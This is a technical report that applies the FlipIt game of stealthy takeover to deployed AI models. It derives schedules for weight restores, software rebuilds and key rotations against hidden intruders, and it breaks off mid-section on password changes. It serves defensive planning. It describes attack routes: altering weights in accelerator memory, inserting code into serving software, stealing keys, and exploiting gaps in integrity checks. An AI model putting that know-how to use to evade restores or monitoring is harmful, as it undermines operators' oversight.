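# FlipIt and the timing of audits, weight restores and key rotations for deployed AI models

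## The FlipIt game and its counterpart in a deployed AI system

FlipIt is a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for control of one resource, such as a password, a signing key or a computer. Either player can seize the resource at any moment, but each seizure deducts a fixed amount from that player's score, and neither player learns of the other's seizure when it happens. Marten van Dijk, Ari Juels, Alina Oprea and Ronald Rivest devised the game to study how often someone should change a key or reinstall a server when a break-in would leave no visible sign. The operator of a deployed AI model has the same problem, because an intruder may have altered the model or the software that runs it, or may hold the keys that protect both, while the service keeps answering users as before.

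### The button and the light

*FLIPIT* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2012) explains the rules by imagining that each player has a control panel with one button and one light. Neither player can see the other's panel. Pressing the button always gives the resource to the player who pressed it. The light flashes if control changed hands and stays dark if the player already held the resource. Each press lowers the player's score, in the paper's example by the value of one second of control. A player can find out who holds the resource only by pressing the button and taking that deduction.

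Each press is a move and has a move cost. The attacker can take the resource at any time, and the defender can only take it back, because the rules include no way to keep the attacker out. Locks and passwords still matter, but only because they raise the attacker's move cost. *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, a companion paper on practical uses by Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, gives the example of a key split across several servers. An attacker who needs every piece has to break into every server, which multiplies the move cost by the number of servers.

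Rivest first presented the game on 15 August 2011, in *Illegitimi non carborundum*, a keynote at the cryptography conference CRYPTO. Rivest (2011) compared most cryptography to the Maginot Line, the French frontier fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. Designers make and distribute keys with great care, then assume that no adversary will steal them. Some research does allow for the theft of part of a key, but Rivest objected that this "just moves the line in the digital sand a bit". FlipIt assumes an adversary who steals everything, does it again after each recovery, and goes unnoticed for a while each time.

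Rivest's three co-authors worked at RSA Laboratories, and the security company RSA had recently suffered such a breach. The intruders reportedly wanted ultimately to reach military secrets or intellectual property in organisations that relied on RSA's authentication tokens. Van Dijk and colleagues cite that breach and Stuxnet, the computer worm that disabled an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The industry calls both attacks advanced persistent threats, meaning long, stealthy campaigns by a well-funded group against a particular target.

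### Keeping score

A player does well by holding the resource for much of the time with few moves. Write k0 for the defender's move cost and k1 for the attacker's, and α0 and α1 for their rates of play, the average number of moves each makes per day. Write γ0 and γ1 for the fraction of time each is in control. The benefits are then

β0 = γ0 − k0α0 and β1 = γ1 − k1α1.

Van Dijk and colleagues define these as averages over an infinitely long game. (Strictly, benefit is the lower limit of the running average, because the average may not converge.) Move costs are measured in units of time. Days are convenient for an AI service, so k0 = 0.5 means that one move costs the defender the equivalent of half a day of control. The attacker's costs are also in days, but the attacker may value a day of control differently.

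The running example in this report is an invented model service. A restore replaces the running model and its serving software with a trusted copy. Each restore takes 0.5 days of control off the operator's score, and each takeover takes 10 days off the attacker's. The operator restores on days 0, 20 and 40. The attacker takes over on days 12 and 45, and scoring stops at the end of day 60, before any further restore.

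The attacker has held the service for 23 days, from day 12 to day 20 and from day 45 to day 60. Two takeovers cost 20, leaving a score of 3, or 0.05 per day. The defender has held it for the other 37 days, and three restores cost 1.5, leaving 35.5, or about 0.59 per day. The restore on day 40 was wasted because the defender was already in control. Rivest calls such a move a "flop" rather than a "flip", and some flops are unavoidable because the players can't see who is in control.

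If the operator had made the third restore on day 50 instead, the move cost would have been the same, but the second takeover would have lasted only five days. The defender's score would have risen to 45.5 and the attacker's would have fallen to −7, a net loss for the attacker across the two takeovers. The later date would have given the defender ten more days of control, but the operator could not have known on day 40 that waiting would be better.

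The two players' shares of time always add up to one, but their benefits add up to less because move costs are subtracted. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024), which extends the game to physical systems, describes FlipIt as zero-sum, but that is true only of the shares of time. In an example from Rivest's talk, two equal players each have a cost of 1 per move. If both move once every ten units of time, each has a benefit of 0.40. If both double their pace, they still split the time evenly, but each benefit falls to 0.30. An arms race can therefore leave both players worse off than if they had both moved less often.

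### What each player knows

The best schedule depends heavily on what the players can find out, and van Dijk and colleagues classify players by what they learn when they move. A non-adaptive player learns nothing useful and could list all its moves before the game begins. A player with last-move feedback learns exactly when the opponent last moved. A player with full-history feedback learns every move both sides have made so far. Below, a blind attacker is a non-adaptive one, and an observing attacker is one who learns when the defender last moved.

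Before play starts, a player may also know the opponent's rate of play, or the whole rule by which the opponent draws the intervals between moves, though never the random draws themselves. This advance information matters only for blind attackers, since an observing attacker can work it out from experience. Knowing the full history is often no more useful than knowing the last move. If the defender draws each interval independently from one fixed distribution, moves before the last one don't help the attacker predict the next.

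Two schedules of that type recur throughout the theory. A periodic schedule has equal intervals, with the first move at a random point within one interval. An exponential schedule has random intervals, and the time since the last move does not help predict how long remains until the next.

The flashing light shows which player held the resource just before the move, but not when that player took it, so it does not quite match any of these classes. Van Dijk and colleagues list this kind of feedback as a possible extension, but none of their theorems covers it. The standard version of the game also changed early on. In Rivest's talk, each move revealed all earlier moves, while in the 2012 paper players get no feedback by default.

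In real systems, one side often learns more than the other about who is in control. Van Dijk and colleagues give the example of passwords. A thief can easily tell that a password has changed by trying to log in, a test they call a probe, but the owner who changes it doesn't learn whether anyone had stolen it. Much the same seems likely for a model service. An intruder whose stolen access key stops working knows that the operator has replaced it, and an intruder on a serving machine notices when the machine restarts. An operator who overwrites the old model without first comparing it with a trusted copy doesn't learn whether anyone had tampered with it. The case to plan for is therefore an attacker who sees more than the defender, unless the operator has done something to change that.

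### Where others have applied the game

FlipIt has a sizeable literature. *FlipDyn in Graphs* lists computing devices, virtual machines and cloud services among the resources that earlier work considered. It also lists FlipThem, a variant in which the players compete for several resources at once. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) adds insiders to the game. *PoolFlip* (2025) trains learning agents to play FlipIt, but there the AI is a player and the resource remains abstract.

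Two other papers come close. *A Re-Keying Game for Encrypted Multi-Agent Control under Persistent Threats* (2026) cites FlipIt and studies replacing an encryption key under a persistent attack, but for a fleet of physical machines under encrypted control. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) study AI models in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. Their attacker controls a server that runs a model and smuggles the model out by hiding pieces of it in ordinary answers. They treat this as a formal security game, but the game is about catching a leak, and the players do not take turns holding the server.

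No published work appears to treat an AI model's weights as the resource in FlipIt. From here on, this report therefore applies the game to deployed models using original reasoning, based on the game's rules and what engineers have written about serving systems. Nobody has tested this reasoning against a real operator's records. The nearest precedents are in the 2012 FlipIt paper, which discusses rebuilding virtual machines from clean images and changing cryptographic keys on a schedule.

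### The parts of a deployed model

RAND, the American research institute, defines a model's weights as the learnable parameters that encode its core capabilities. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design guide for protecting models while they run. The weights are stored as a very large file of numbers, ideally encrypted. The operator uses one stored version as the reference copy for restores.

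To serve users, the operator loads the model's weights from a stored file into the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, methods for computing on encrypted numbers are still too slow at this scale, so the system has to decrypt the weights to use them. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights in accelerator memory, points out that operators replicate a model across many accelerators and keep it there for long periods. A deployed model therefore exists as one stored file and many live copies. Tampering with the file doesn't affect users until a machine next loads it, while tampering with a live copy affects only the traffic that copy serves and lasts until the next reload.

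The serving software around the weights loads the model, passes users' requests to it and returns the answers. Cohere's *Security Model*, the documentation of a commercial AI service, lists this software and the company that supplies the machines among the parties that could read users' data in a conventional deployment. An attacker who controls the software has little need to touch the weights. *TensorCommitments* (2026), a scheme for checking that a model ran as it should, considers attacks that change the instructions the model receives or the answer it returns, both of which can leave every parameter intact.

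Some of the system's keys decrypt the weights, some sign files so that their origin can be verified, and some give administrators access to the control plane. The control plane is the set of interfaces staff use to shut down, copy or reconfigure the service, including its security rules. A thief with an administrator's credentials may be able to reach every other part of the system.

The table gives a plausible move for each side on each part. Its attacks on weights draw on the threat model in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025).

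| Part | A move by the attacker | A move by the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | Swap or edit the file in the repository or in storage | Put back a version that matches a trusted record |
| Copies in accelerator memory | Change parameters after loading, through a memory bug or a malicious device with direct access to memory | Reload the weights from the reference copy |
| Serving software | Insert code into the programs that load and run the model | Rebuild the machines from a clean image |
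| Keys | Steal a decryption, signing or administrator's key | Rotate the key, so that the old one stops working |

In the running example, a restore covers the second and third rows together. The table doesn't include audits, because checking a file against its record gives the operator information but doesn't retake control of anything. The original game has no such action, though Rivest's closing list of open questions includes adding a low-cost "check". The omission matters for AI services, where checking a file may cost far less than replacing it.

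It is at least reasonable to plan for a takeover of such a system that the operator does not notice at once. Spoczynski and Melara, two researchers at Intel, write that once a model has passed its first check, continuous monitoring of its integrity is "typically absent or limited". This is their judgement of common practice, made while proposing a remedy, and not a measurement. They say one obstacle is the time needed to compute a cryptographic fingerprint of a model on an ordinary processor, which can be several minutes for a 100-gigabyte model and can exceed tens of minutes for one near a terabyte. They also describe a gap between check and use, in which an attacker with access to accelerator memory alters the weights after the ordinary processor has approved them.

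### What the game takes for granted

FlipIt's results follow from its rules, and a model service may break several of them. These assumptions carry the most weight:

1. Moves take effect at once. An operator with many serving machines will usually restore them in turn, since restarting all of them together would interrupt the service. Van Dijk and colleagues raise the same difficulty for data centres full of virtual machines. While the work is under way, part of the fleet is clean and part of it may not be.

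2. A move always succeeds, and it recovers everything. Van Dijk and colleagues sketch a variant in which a move works only with some probability, and another in which the defender can choose between a cheap patch and a full reinstallation. In the second variant the patch fails against an intruder who came in through a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

3. There is one resource, and one player holds all of it. *BG-FlipIn* states this outright as a rule of the game. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, argues that the thing to secure is the whole assembly of model, memory, tools and credentials, and warns that replacing only the model leaves a malicious add-on where it was.

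4. Both players know both move costs from the start. An operator can measure what a restore costs in staff time and lost service. What a takeover costs an intruder is a guess, and in the running example the figure of 10 days is pure invention.

5. Only time in control counts. Ten days of control are worth ten times as much as one, whatever the attacker does with them, and because benefit is an average over endless play, any single episode has no weight in it at all. Van Dijk and colleagues accordingly offer the game as a model of a whole intrusion campaign only where the attacker wants persistent control, "as opposed to achieving a one-time mission". Copying a model's weights is a one-time mission, and no later restore gets the copy back.

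## How often to move when neither side can see the other

Under those assumptions, the simplest version of FlipIt has two players who can't see each other's moves. Each moves at a fixed interval from a random starting point, so a strategy is just the length of that interval. The start is random because an opponent who knew it could work out every later move and act just after each one. Researchers still build on this version, and *BG-FlipIn* uses it to model regular defensive checks.

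### The attacker's share of the time

Suppose the defender moves at least as often as the attacker. The interval between two restores lasts δ0 = 1/α0 days. The attacker's interval, δ1 = 1/α1, is at least as long, so no more than one attack can fall between two restores. The chance that one does is δ0/δ1, which equals α1/α0. An attack is equally likely to land anywhere in the interval, so on average the attacker keeps the resource for half of it. The attacker's share of the time is therefore α1/(2α0), and subtracting the move costs gives

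β0 = 1 − α1/(2α0) − k0α0 and β1 = α1/(2α0) − k1α1.

If the attacker is the faster player, the same argument applies with the roles exchanged. The defender's share is then α0/(2α1), and

β0 = α0/(2α1) − k0α0 and β1 = 1 − α0/(2α1) − k1α1.

In the running example, where a restore costs 0.5 days and a takeover costs 10, suppose the operator restores every 40 days and the attacker strikes every 100. Four in ten of the intervals between restores contain an attack, and each attack lasts 20 days on average, so the attacker holds the service 20% of the time. The operator's benefit is 1 − 0.2 − 0.5/40, or about 0.79. The attacker's is 0.2 − 10/100 = 0.1.

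These figures are averages over the random starting points, and a single game can turn out differently. If the attacker's interval is an exact multiple of the defender's, every attack comes at the same point after a restore, so an attacker lucky enough to strike one day after a restore will do so every time. Rivest avoided the problem by assuming that each player's timing drifts slightly. Van Dijk and colleagues instead have a player draw a new random starting point at the 1st, 4th, 9th, 16th move and so on, so that the benefit in any single game settles towards the average.

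### The equilibrium rates

More frequent restores cut each takeover short, but with diminishing returns. While the defender is the faster player, raising α0 slightly recovers control at the rate α1/(2α0²) and adds cost at the rate k0. The two balance when

α0 = √(α1/(2k0)).

If the attacker moves four times as often, the defender should therefore move only twice as often. Once the attack rate passes 1/(2k0), the defender should stop restoring, because the benefit no longer covers the cost at any rate. In the running example, this would take more than one takeover a day. The attacker's best reply has the same form, √(α0/(2k1)), and the attacker should stop once the defender's rate passes 1/(2k1).

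A Nash equilibrium is a pair of rates at which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Theorem 1 in the FlipIt paper gives the equilibrium for each ordering of the move costs.

| Move costs | Defender's rate α0 | Attacker's rate α1 | Defender's benefit | Attacker's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k0 < k1 | 1/(2k1) | k0/(2k1²) | 1 − k0/k1 | 0 |
| k0 = k1 | 1/(2k0) | 1/(2k0) | 0 | 0 |
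| k0 > k1 | k1/(2k0²) | 1/(2k0) | 0 | 1 − k1/k0 |

The case that matters most for an operator is k0 < k1, where restoring takes fewer resources than attacking. The defender's rate can then settle only at 1/(2k1). If the defender moved more slowly, the attacker's best reply would be to move faster than the defender, who would then want to overtake the attacker, so the rates could not settle. If the defender moved faster than 1/(2k1), the attacker would stop, and the defender would have no reason to keep restoring.

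When the defender restores at that rate, the attacker breaks even at any attack rate up to the defender's own, so the attacker's score does not determine how often it attacks. The equilibrium attack rate is the one that makes 1/(2k1) the defender's best reply. Setting √(α1/(2k0)) equal to 1/(2k1) gives α1 = k0/(2k1²).

The defender's equilibrium rate depends on the attacker's cost, not the defender's own. If restores cost half as much, the operator would keep the same schedule and the attack rate would halve.

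Van Dijk and colleagues illustrate the theorem with k0 = 1 and k1 = 1.5. The defender moves at a rate of 1/3 and the attacker at 2/9. The defender is in control two thirds of the time and spends 1/3 on moves, which leaves a benefit of 1/3. The attacker is in control for the other third and also spends 1/3 on moves, which leaves a benefit of 0.

In the running example the costs are much further apart. The operator's equilibrium rate is 1/(2 × 10), or one restore every 20 days. The attacker's is 0.5/(2 × 10²), or one takeover every 400 days. Each takeover lasts 10 days on average, so the attacker holds the service 2.5% of the time. Restores cost the operator another 2.5% (0.5/20), which leaves it a benefit of 0.95. The attacker's benefit is zero, because each takeover costs the equivalent of 10 days of control and gains 10 days on average.

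The operator can't improve on this by restoring more or less often while the attack rate stays the same. Restoring every 10 days would halve the time lost to attacks but double the cost of restores, for a benefit of 0.9375. Restoring every 40 days would do the reverse, for the same benefit.

An average takeover of 10 days would be short compared with real intrusions. *Time-Dependent Strategies in Games of Timing* (Merlevede, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) cites incident data in which organisations took about 200 days on average to detect a successful attack. The operator in the example never detects a takeover, but the schedule ends each one within 20 days, provided that a restore removes the intruder.

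### Why even spacing beats irregular spacing

So far both players have moved at equal intervals. With the same number of restores, an irregular schedule does worse against a blind attacker, because it contains some long gaps, and an attack is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one.

Suppose an operator averages one restore every 20 days but tosses a coin each time to decide between waiting about 10 days and about 30. Half the gaps are long, but they cover three quarters of the time, so an attack at a random moment has a three-in-four chance of landing in one. The average time from such an attack to the next restore is 12.5 days. It would be 10 days with equal 20-day intervals and 20 days with an exponential schedule of the same average rate, so an occasional attacker gets twice as much control from each takeover under the exponential schedule as under equal intervals.

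Van Dijk and colleagues prove the general result for renewal schedules, in which the player draws every interval independently from one fixed distribution. The coin-toss and exponential schedules both belong to this class. The proof works with the time since each player's last move, which they call the age. The player with the smaller age is in control. If a player's intervals have mean μ and cumulative distribution F, then at a random moment late in the game the age has density

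f*(x) = (1 − F(x))/μ.

The defender is in control whenever the attacker's age is greater than the defender's. Writing F1* for the cumulative distribution of the attacker's age, Theorems 2 and 3 amount to

γ0 = ∫ f0*(x) (1 − F1*(x)) dx,

where the integral runs over all ages x from zero upwards. Theorem 2 covers renewal schedules, apart from those whose intervals are all multiples of one fixed unit, and Theorem 3 adds periodic ones.

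Theorem 4 follows from the shape of this formula. The second factor is the chance that the attacker's last move is more than x days old, which never increases as x grows. The defender therefore wants to keep the age small as much of the time as possible. Because 1 − F(x) is at most 1 and μ is 1/α0, the density f0* can never exceed α0. It must also integrate to 1, so the defender does best by keeping the density at α0 from age zero to age 1/α0, and only a periodic schedule does that.

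If the defender restores the weights exactly every 20 days, the last restore is never more than 20 days old. When the gaps between restores are exponentially distributed with the same average, the last restore is more than 20 days old about 37% of the time.

The periodic schedule thus beats every other renewal schedule of the same rate, whichever renewal or periodic schedule the opponent uses. Game theorists call this strong dominance. It also holds for the attacker, even if either player knows the other's rate. Once both players discard the schedules that a periodic one beats, only periodic schedules remain, so Theorem 1 applies to the whole renewal game.

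Both players might nevertheless be better off if neither used the better schedule. Rivest worked out the equilibrium for two exponential players with the same costs as before, k0 = 1 and k1 = 1.5. The defender moves at a rate of 0.24 and the attacker at 0.16, and they hold the resource 60% and 40% of the time. The defender's benefit is 0.36, slightly more than the 1/3 from periodic play. The attacker's is 0.16 instead of zero. (Rivest's slide prints 6/25 for the attacker, but that is the attacker's spending on moves. The rates and shares on the same slide give 4/25.)

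Both gain because both move less often. But either could do better by spacing its moves evenly. If the defender kept its rate of 0.24 but made the intervals equal, its share of the time would rise from 60% to 73%. The attacker has the same incentive to switch, so this slower pace would not last.

### Restoring often enough to make attacks unprofitable

When the defender is the faster player, the attacker's benefit can also be written as

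β1 = α1 × (1/(2α0) − k1).

The bracket is the attacker's average profit on one takeover, which is half an interval of control minus the cost of the move. It is negative when α0 exceeds 1/(2k1), that is, when the defender's interval is shorter than 2k1. Takeovers then lose on average, so a rational blind attacker stops attacking. Attacking more often than the defender restores doesn't help, because some of the extra moves happen when the attacker already holds the resource.

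In the running example, the threshold is 20 days. If the operator restores the weights every 19 days, a takeover takes effort worth 10 days of control and gives the attacker 9.5 days of control on average.

This result covers more attackers than Theorem 4 does. Van Dijk and colleagues state it for every blind strategy, including irregular ones that no fixed distribution describes. Because the defender's starting point is random, any date the attacker might choose is equally likely to fall anywhere between two restores. No list of dates drawn up in advance can do better than half an interval per takeover. (An attacker who can see restores happen can do better, by striking straight after one.)

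Drop-out also requires k0, the control time the defender gives up per move, to be low enough. A defender who restores just often enough to drive the attacker out gives up k0/(2k1) of each day to restores, which is 2.5% for the operator in the example. If each restore took 20 days of control instead of 0.5, the same schedule would use up all the control it protected.

### Announcing the rate

At equilibrium, the attacker breaks even by attacking every 400 days, but would also break even by attacking every 20 days. At the 20-day interval, the attacker would hold the service half the time and the operator's benefit would fall to 0.475. Restoring slightly faster would make every attack a loss for the attacker, but an attacker who doesn't know the operator's rate couldn't tell.

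In Theorem 5, the defender therefore chooses a rate first. The attacker learns the rate but not the dates, and makes the best reply. If the rate is below 1/(2k1), the attacker moves faster than the defender, and the defender's benefit is √(k1α0/2) − k0α0. If the rate is above 1/(2k1), the attacker never moves, and the defender's benefit is 1 − k0α0. The table applies these formulas to the running example.

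| Announced interval between restores | Attacker's best reply | Operator's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | No attacks | 0.95 |
| 19 days | No attacks | 0.974 |
| Just under 20 days | No attacks | Just under 0.975 |
| Exactly 20 days | Any rate up to one takeover every 20 days | Between 0.475 and 0.975 |
| 21 days | One takeover every 20.5 days | 0.46 |
| 40 days | One takeover every 28 days | 0.34 |

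The operator should announce an interval slightly shorter than 20 days. There is no single best interval, because 19.9 days is better than 19.8 and 19.99 is better still, but at exactly 20 days the attacker no longer has a reason to stay out. In practice, the asymmetry in the table matters more. An interval one day too short lowers the operator's payoff by about 0.001, while one that is a day too long lowers it by about half.

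Compared with the equilibrium, the operator gains 0.025, exactly the time it used to lose to attacks, and the number of restores hardly changes. If no attacks were coming, an operator who had made no promise would want to save money by restoring less often, and an attacker who understood this would attack from time to time. A binding announcement helps because it rules out this saving, so the attacker has nothing to gain by attacking.

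The gain from announcing is much larger when the two sides' move costs are closer together. With k0 = 1 and k1 = 1.5, announcing raises the defender's benefit from 1/3 to nearly 2/3, and with equal costs it raises it from zero to nearly 0.5. Deterrence remains the defender's best policy until the attacker's move cost falls below 4 − √12 (about 0.54) times the defender's.

Below that point, the defender does better by tolerating attacks and announcing a slow rate of k1/(8k0²), to which the attacker replies with a rate of 1/(4k0). If the attacker's move costs half as much as the defender's, the defender's benefit is 0.0625, compared with zero at the equilibrium. The attacker's benefit also rises, from 0.5 to 0.75, because both players move less often.

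Zhang, Zheng and Shroff (2015) also describe an advantage to committing first. In *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources*, they model a defender of several machines who announces a strategy before the attacker chooses one, and note that this can give the defender a higher payoff than the Nash equilibrium. Their attacker sees every restore, so the advantage does not depend on the attacker being unable to see the defender's moves.

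### What deterrence asks of the attacker

The announcement works only if the attacker hears it and believes it. The operator must also keep restoring a service that nobody seems to be attacking, when a manager looking for savings would question the expense. The announcement should give the rate but keep the dates secret. The 20-day threshold is based on a guess about the attacker's cost, so an attacker whose cost is lower than the operator guessed may not be deterred.

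The game also assumes that the attacker gains nothing extra from the operator's loss of control. If an intruder values each day the operator loses as much as a day it gains, every day of control counts double, and a takeover breaks even after 5 days instead of 10. To deter this intruder, the operator would have to restore more often than every 10 days. Its benefit would still be nearly 0.95, about what it gets in the equilibrium. The operator can therefore leave a generous margin, but only because a restore takes far fewer resources than a takeover.

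Finally, the attacker has to work out that attacking isn't worthwhile. The best evidence on how people play comes from *A Behavioral Investigation of the FlipIt Game* (Nochenson and Grossklags, 2013), a study that recruited 310 people online to play against a computer. Each person played a practice round and five paid rounds of 20 seconds. The computer moved periodically, at an interval between one and five seconds that changed every round. The study split the players into six groups and gave each group different information about the opponent.

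Players improved with practice, and those with more information generally improved faster. But knowing the opponent's rate did not reliably help. Players who knew only that the computer moved periodically earned about 1.5 cents more per round than players who knew nothing about how it moved, in a game where a tied round paid 10 cents. Players who also knew the computer's rate earned only about 0.6 cents more than the uninformed group, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

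This is a weak reason to doubt that announcing a rate will always produce the calculated reply, because a professional intruder has months to plan and far more at stake than a few cents. The experiment also could not show whether people drop out when they should. Nochenson and Grossklags paid players according to the difference between their score and the computer's, so each second taken from the computer counted twice, as it does for the spiteful intruder above. Each move took the equivalent of one second of control off the player's score. With this scoring, even the fastest computer opponent was slow enough for a randomly timed move to break even.

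### What the theorems leave open

Theorem 4 compares only renewal schedules, but a blind player could follow many others. For example, an operator might restore twice in quick succession and then wait, or restore more often in the weeks after releasing a new model. Van Dijk and colleagues list as an open problem whether periodic schedules still dominate when players can use any blind schedule. They wrote in their February 2012 preprint that they had already analysed general blind defence and would publish the results later, but in the journal version they leave the game with general blind play to future work.

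Rivest stated in 2011 that a defender's best blind strategy against a periodic attacker is also periodic. Zhang and colleagues proved a similar result for an attacker who waits a random time after each restore, with every wait drawn from the same distribution. Each result covers a defender's reply to one kind of attacker, but they don't identify the schedules that neither side would want to change if both could choose freely.

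*Extending the analysis of the FlipIt game*, a 2013 MIT master's thesis by Rossides that Rivest supervised, studied a defender with a "biperiodic" strategy against both blind and better-informed attackers. The defender's intervals still come from one fixed distribution, so the thesis left the wider question open. In 2015, Zhang and colleagues counted only two versions of FlipIt with a full equilibrium analysis, one of which was the periodic game.

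Theorem 4 can also fail if the attacker knows more than the defender's rate, because it compares the defender's schedules against an attacker whose schedule stays fixed. An attacker who learns the distribution of the defender's intervals may change pace in response. Van Dijk and colleagues report that a defender who moves at exponentially distributed intervals then does better than a periodic one whenever the attacker's move cost is less than twice the defender's.

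The paper's formulas do not support so wide a range. At equal costs, Theorem 5 gives a periodic defender nearly 0.5, while the paper's table gives an exponential defender about 0.13. When the attacker's move costs half as much as the defender's, the two schedules give almost the same value, about 0.06. An operator whose restores cost a twentieth as much as a takeover can ignore this exception.

The theorems also assume that a day of control next year is worth as much as a day now, but a model loses value as newer ones replace it. Merlevede and colleagues analyse a version in which the resource's value declines exponentially, and they space moves so that the resource yields equal value between consecutive moves. Suppose a model's value halves every 200 days and the operator wants a restore after each tenth of its total value has passed. The first tenth takes 30 days and the ninth takes 200,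 so the intervals lengthen as the model ages. The operator makes only a limited number of restores over the model's life, whereas the periodic schedules of the original game go on forever.

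## Fixed or random schedules when the attacker can see the defender move

Evenly spaced moves work against an attacker who can't see them and so can't time its attacks around them. But if restores come every 20 days, an attacker who learns the date of one can work out all the others. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore advise a defender facing an observing attacker to move at random intervals. In 2013, Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags studied a close relative of FlipIt in *Mitigating Covert Compromises* and instead recommended fixed intervals that the defender announces publicly. Each recommendation follows from its own assumptions, so the operator of a model service has to find out which assumptions fit its intruder.

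### What a fixed schedule loses

In the 2012 game, an observing attacker learns when the defender last moved, but only by making a move and paying for it. If the attacker knows the interval, a single takeover gives away the rest of a fixed schedule. From then on the attacker moves immediately after each restore. The defender's share of the time falls to zero, which leaves

β0 = −k0/δ0 and β1 = 1 − k1/δ0.

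In the running example, an operator who restores every 20 days now gets a benefit of −0.025, and the attacker gets 0.5. The operator would do better by never restoring. Against a blind attacker, the same schedule was the equilibrium and held the attacker's benefit to zero.

A fast enough schedule still drives out the attacker. A well-timed takeover gains a whole interval of control, compared with an average of half an interval for a blind one, so attacking is worthwhile until the interval is shorter than k1. The defender must therefore move at a rate above 1/k1, twice the rate that drives out a blind attacker. In the running example, that means restoring slightly more often than every 10 days, for a benefit of just under 0.95. Against a blind attacker the operator could get nearly 0.975, so the attacker's better information lowers this operator's benefit by only 0.025.

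The danger is that the operator overestimates k1. If a takeover costs the attacker the equivalent of 9 days of control but the operator restores every 10 days, the attacker profits from every takeover and holds the service all the time.

### Why random intervals help

If the defender restores weights on an exponential schedule, knowing the date of the last restore doesn't help the attacker. An attacker that observes the restores can therefore do no better than to ignore what it learns and move at equal intervals, or not move at all (Theorem 6 in the FlipIt paper).

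Suppose the defender restores at an average rate of λ and the attacker moves every δ days. The time from a takeover to the next restore averages 1/λ, but the attacker moves again after δ days in any case, so each move secures an average of (1 − e^(−λδ))/λ days. The benefits are

β1 = (1 − e^(−λδ))/(λδ) − k1/δ and β0 = 1 − (1 − e^(−λδ))/(λδ) − k0λ.

The attacker picks the δ that maximises β1. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition in Theorem 7:

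e^(−λδ) (1 + λδ) = 1 − λk1.

When λ reaches 1/k1, the right-hand side is zero and no finite δ satisfies the equation. The next restore is then at most k1 days away on average, so the attacker cannot expect to recover the cost of a takeover and drops out.

Theorem 8 finds the defender's best λ, given that the attacker will reply in this way. The answer depends on the ratio of the move costs. If the defender's move costs less than 0.854 times the attacker's, the defender should move at the rate 1/k1 and drive the attacker out, for a benefit of 1 − k0/k1. Above that ratio, deterrence costs too much, and the defender should tolerate attacks and move at the slower rate

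λ = (1 − (1 + z)e^(−z))/k1, where z solves k0/k1 = (e^z − 1 − z)/z³.

Here z is the average number of restores between two consecutive attacks. If a move costs each player one day of control, z is about 0.62. The defender restores about every 7.7 days and gets a benefit of 0.126. The attacker moves every 4.8 days and holds the resource 74% of the time. The switch at 0.854 is abrupt, and a defender whose costs rise past it should restore less than a fifth as often as before.

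The running example is far below the threshold, with a ratio of 0.05. The operator should restore at random intervals averaging 10 days, which gives a benefit of 0.95. A fixed interval just under 10 days gives practically the same benefit, so randomness adds almost nothing when the operator has guessed the attacker's cost correctly, but it helps when the guess is too high. The table applies Theorem 7 to an operator who restores every 10 days, either exactly or on average, when the true cost of a takeover differs from the guess.

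| True cost of a takeover | Attacker's share, fixed intervals | Operator's benefit, fixed intervals | Attacker's share, exponential intervals | Operator's benefit, exponential intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 0% | 0.95 | 0% | 0.95 |
| 9.9 days | 100% | −0.05 | 15% | 0.80 |
| 8 days | 100% | −0.05 | 32% | 0.63 |
| 5 days | 100% | −0.05 | 48% | 0.47 |

If the operator overestimates the attacker's cost by 1%, it loses the service all the time under the fixed schedule. Under the exponential schedule, it loses the service 15% of the time, although the attacker barely breaks even by taking it. If the operator overestimates the cost by a factor of two, it still keeps the service slightly more than half the time under the exponential schedule.

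### Leaving out the short gaps

An exponential schedule wastes some moves because some restores come soon after the previous one. Van Dijk and colleagues tried a "delayed exponential" schedule, in which the defender waits a fixed time Δ after each move and then a further, exponentially distributed time. An attacker who finds that the last restore was less than Δ ago does best to wait out the rest of Δ and then a further time δ′ (Theorem 9). If the last restore was longer ago, the attacker does best to wait only δ′.

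The theorem does not say how long δ′ is, so the paper estimates it by simulation. Each pair of strategies played ten games of 100,000 time steps, and the results were averaged. The simulations covered fixed waits of up to 50 steps and a range of rates for the random part, with a search for the attacker's best δ′ for each combination. Some of the defender's benefits are listed below.

| Attacker's move cost ÷ defender's | Exponential | Delayed exponential |
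|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.062 | 0.082 |
| 1 | 0.126 | 0.156 |
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.858 |

When the attacker's moves cost twice as much as the defender's, the attacker drops out under either schedule, and the delayed schedule's whole gain comes from the defender moving less often. The defender has to move every 10 steps on average with the exponential schedule, but only every 17.9 with the delayed one, which waits 12 steps and then about 6 more on average.

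An attacker decides whether to drop out based on its own move cost, which was 10 steps in that simulation and is 10 days in the running example, so the same schedule should carry over. An operator who waited 12 days after each restore, and then a random time averaging 6 days, would have a benefit of about 0.97, nearly as high as against a blind attacker.

Nobody has shown that the delayed exponential schedule is the best one. Van Dijk and colleagues leave open which renewal schedule a defender should use against an observing attacker, and how the attacker should reply to most of them. They tested a "greedy" attacker, who times each move to maximise the benefit up to that move. The greedy rule finds the best reply to an exponential schedule, but it fails against a schedule they constructed, in which 99% of the gaps between moves last 1,000 time units and the rest last one. *QFlip* (2019) addresses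 general adaptive play with a strategy that uses reinforcement learning to learn when to move.

### The 90-day password rule

Bowers and colleagues applied these theorems to the common rule that staff must change their passwords every 90 days. They treated a password thief as an observing attacker, since the thief notices each change and often knows the 90-day rule. They then assigned prices to both sides' moves for a corporate e-mail account.

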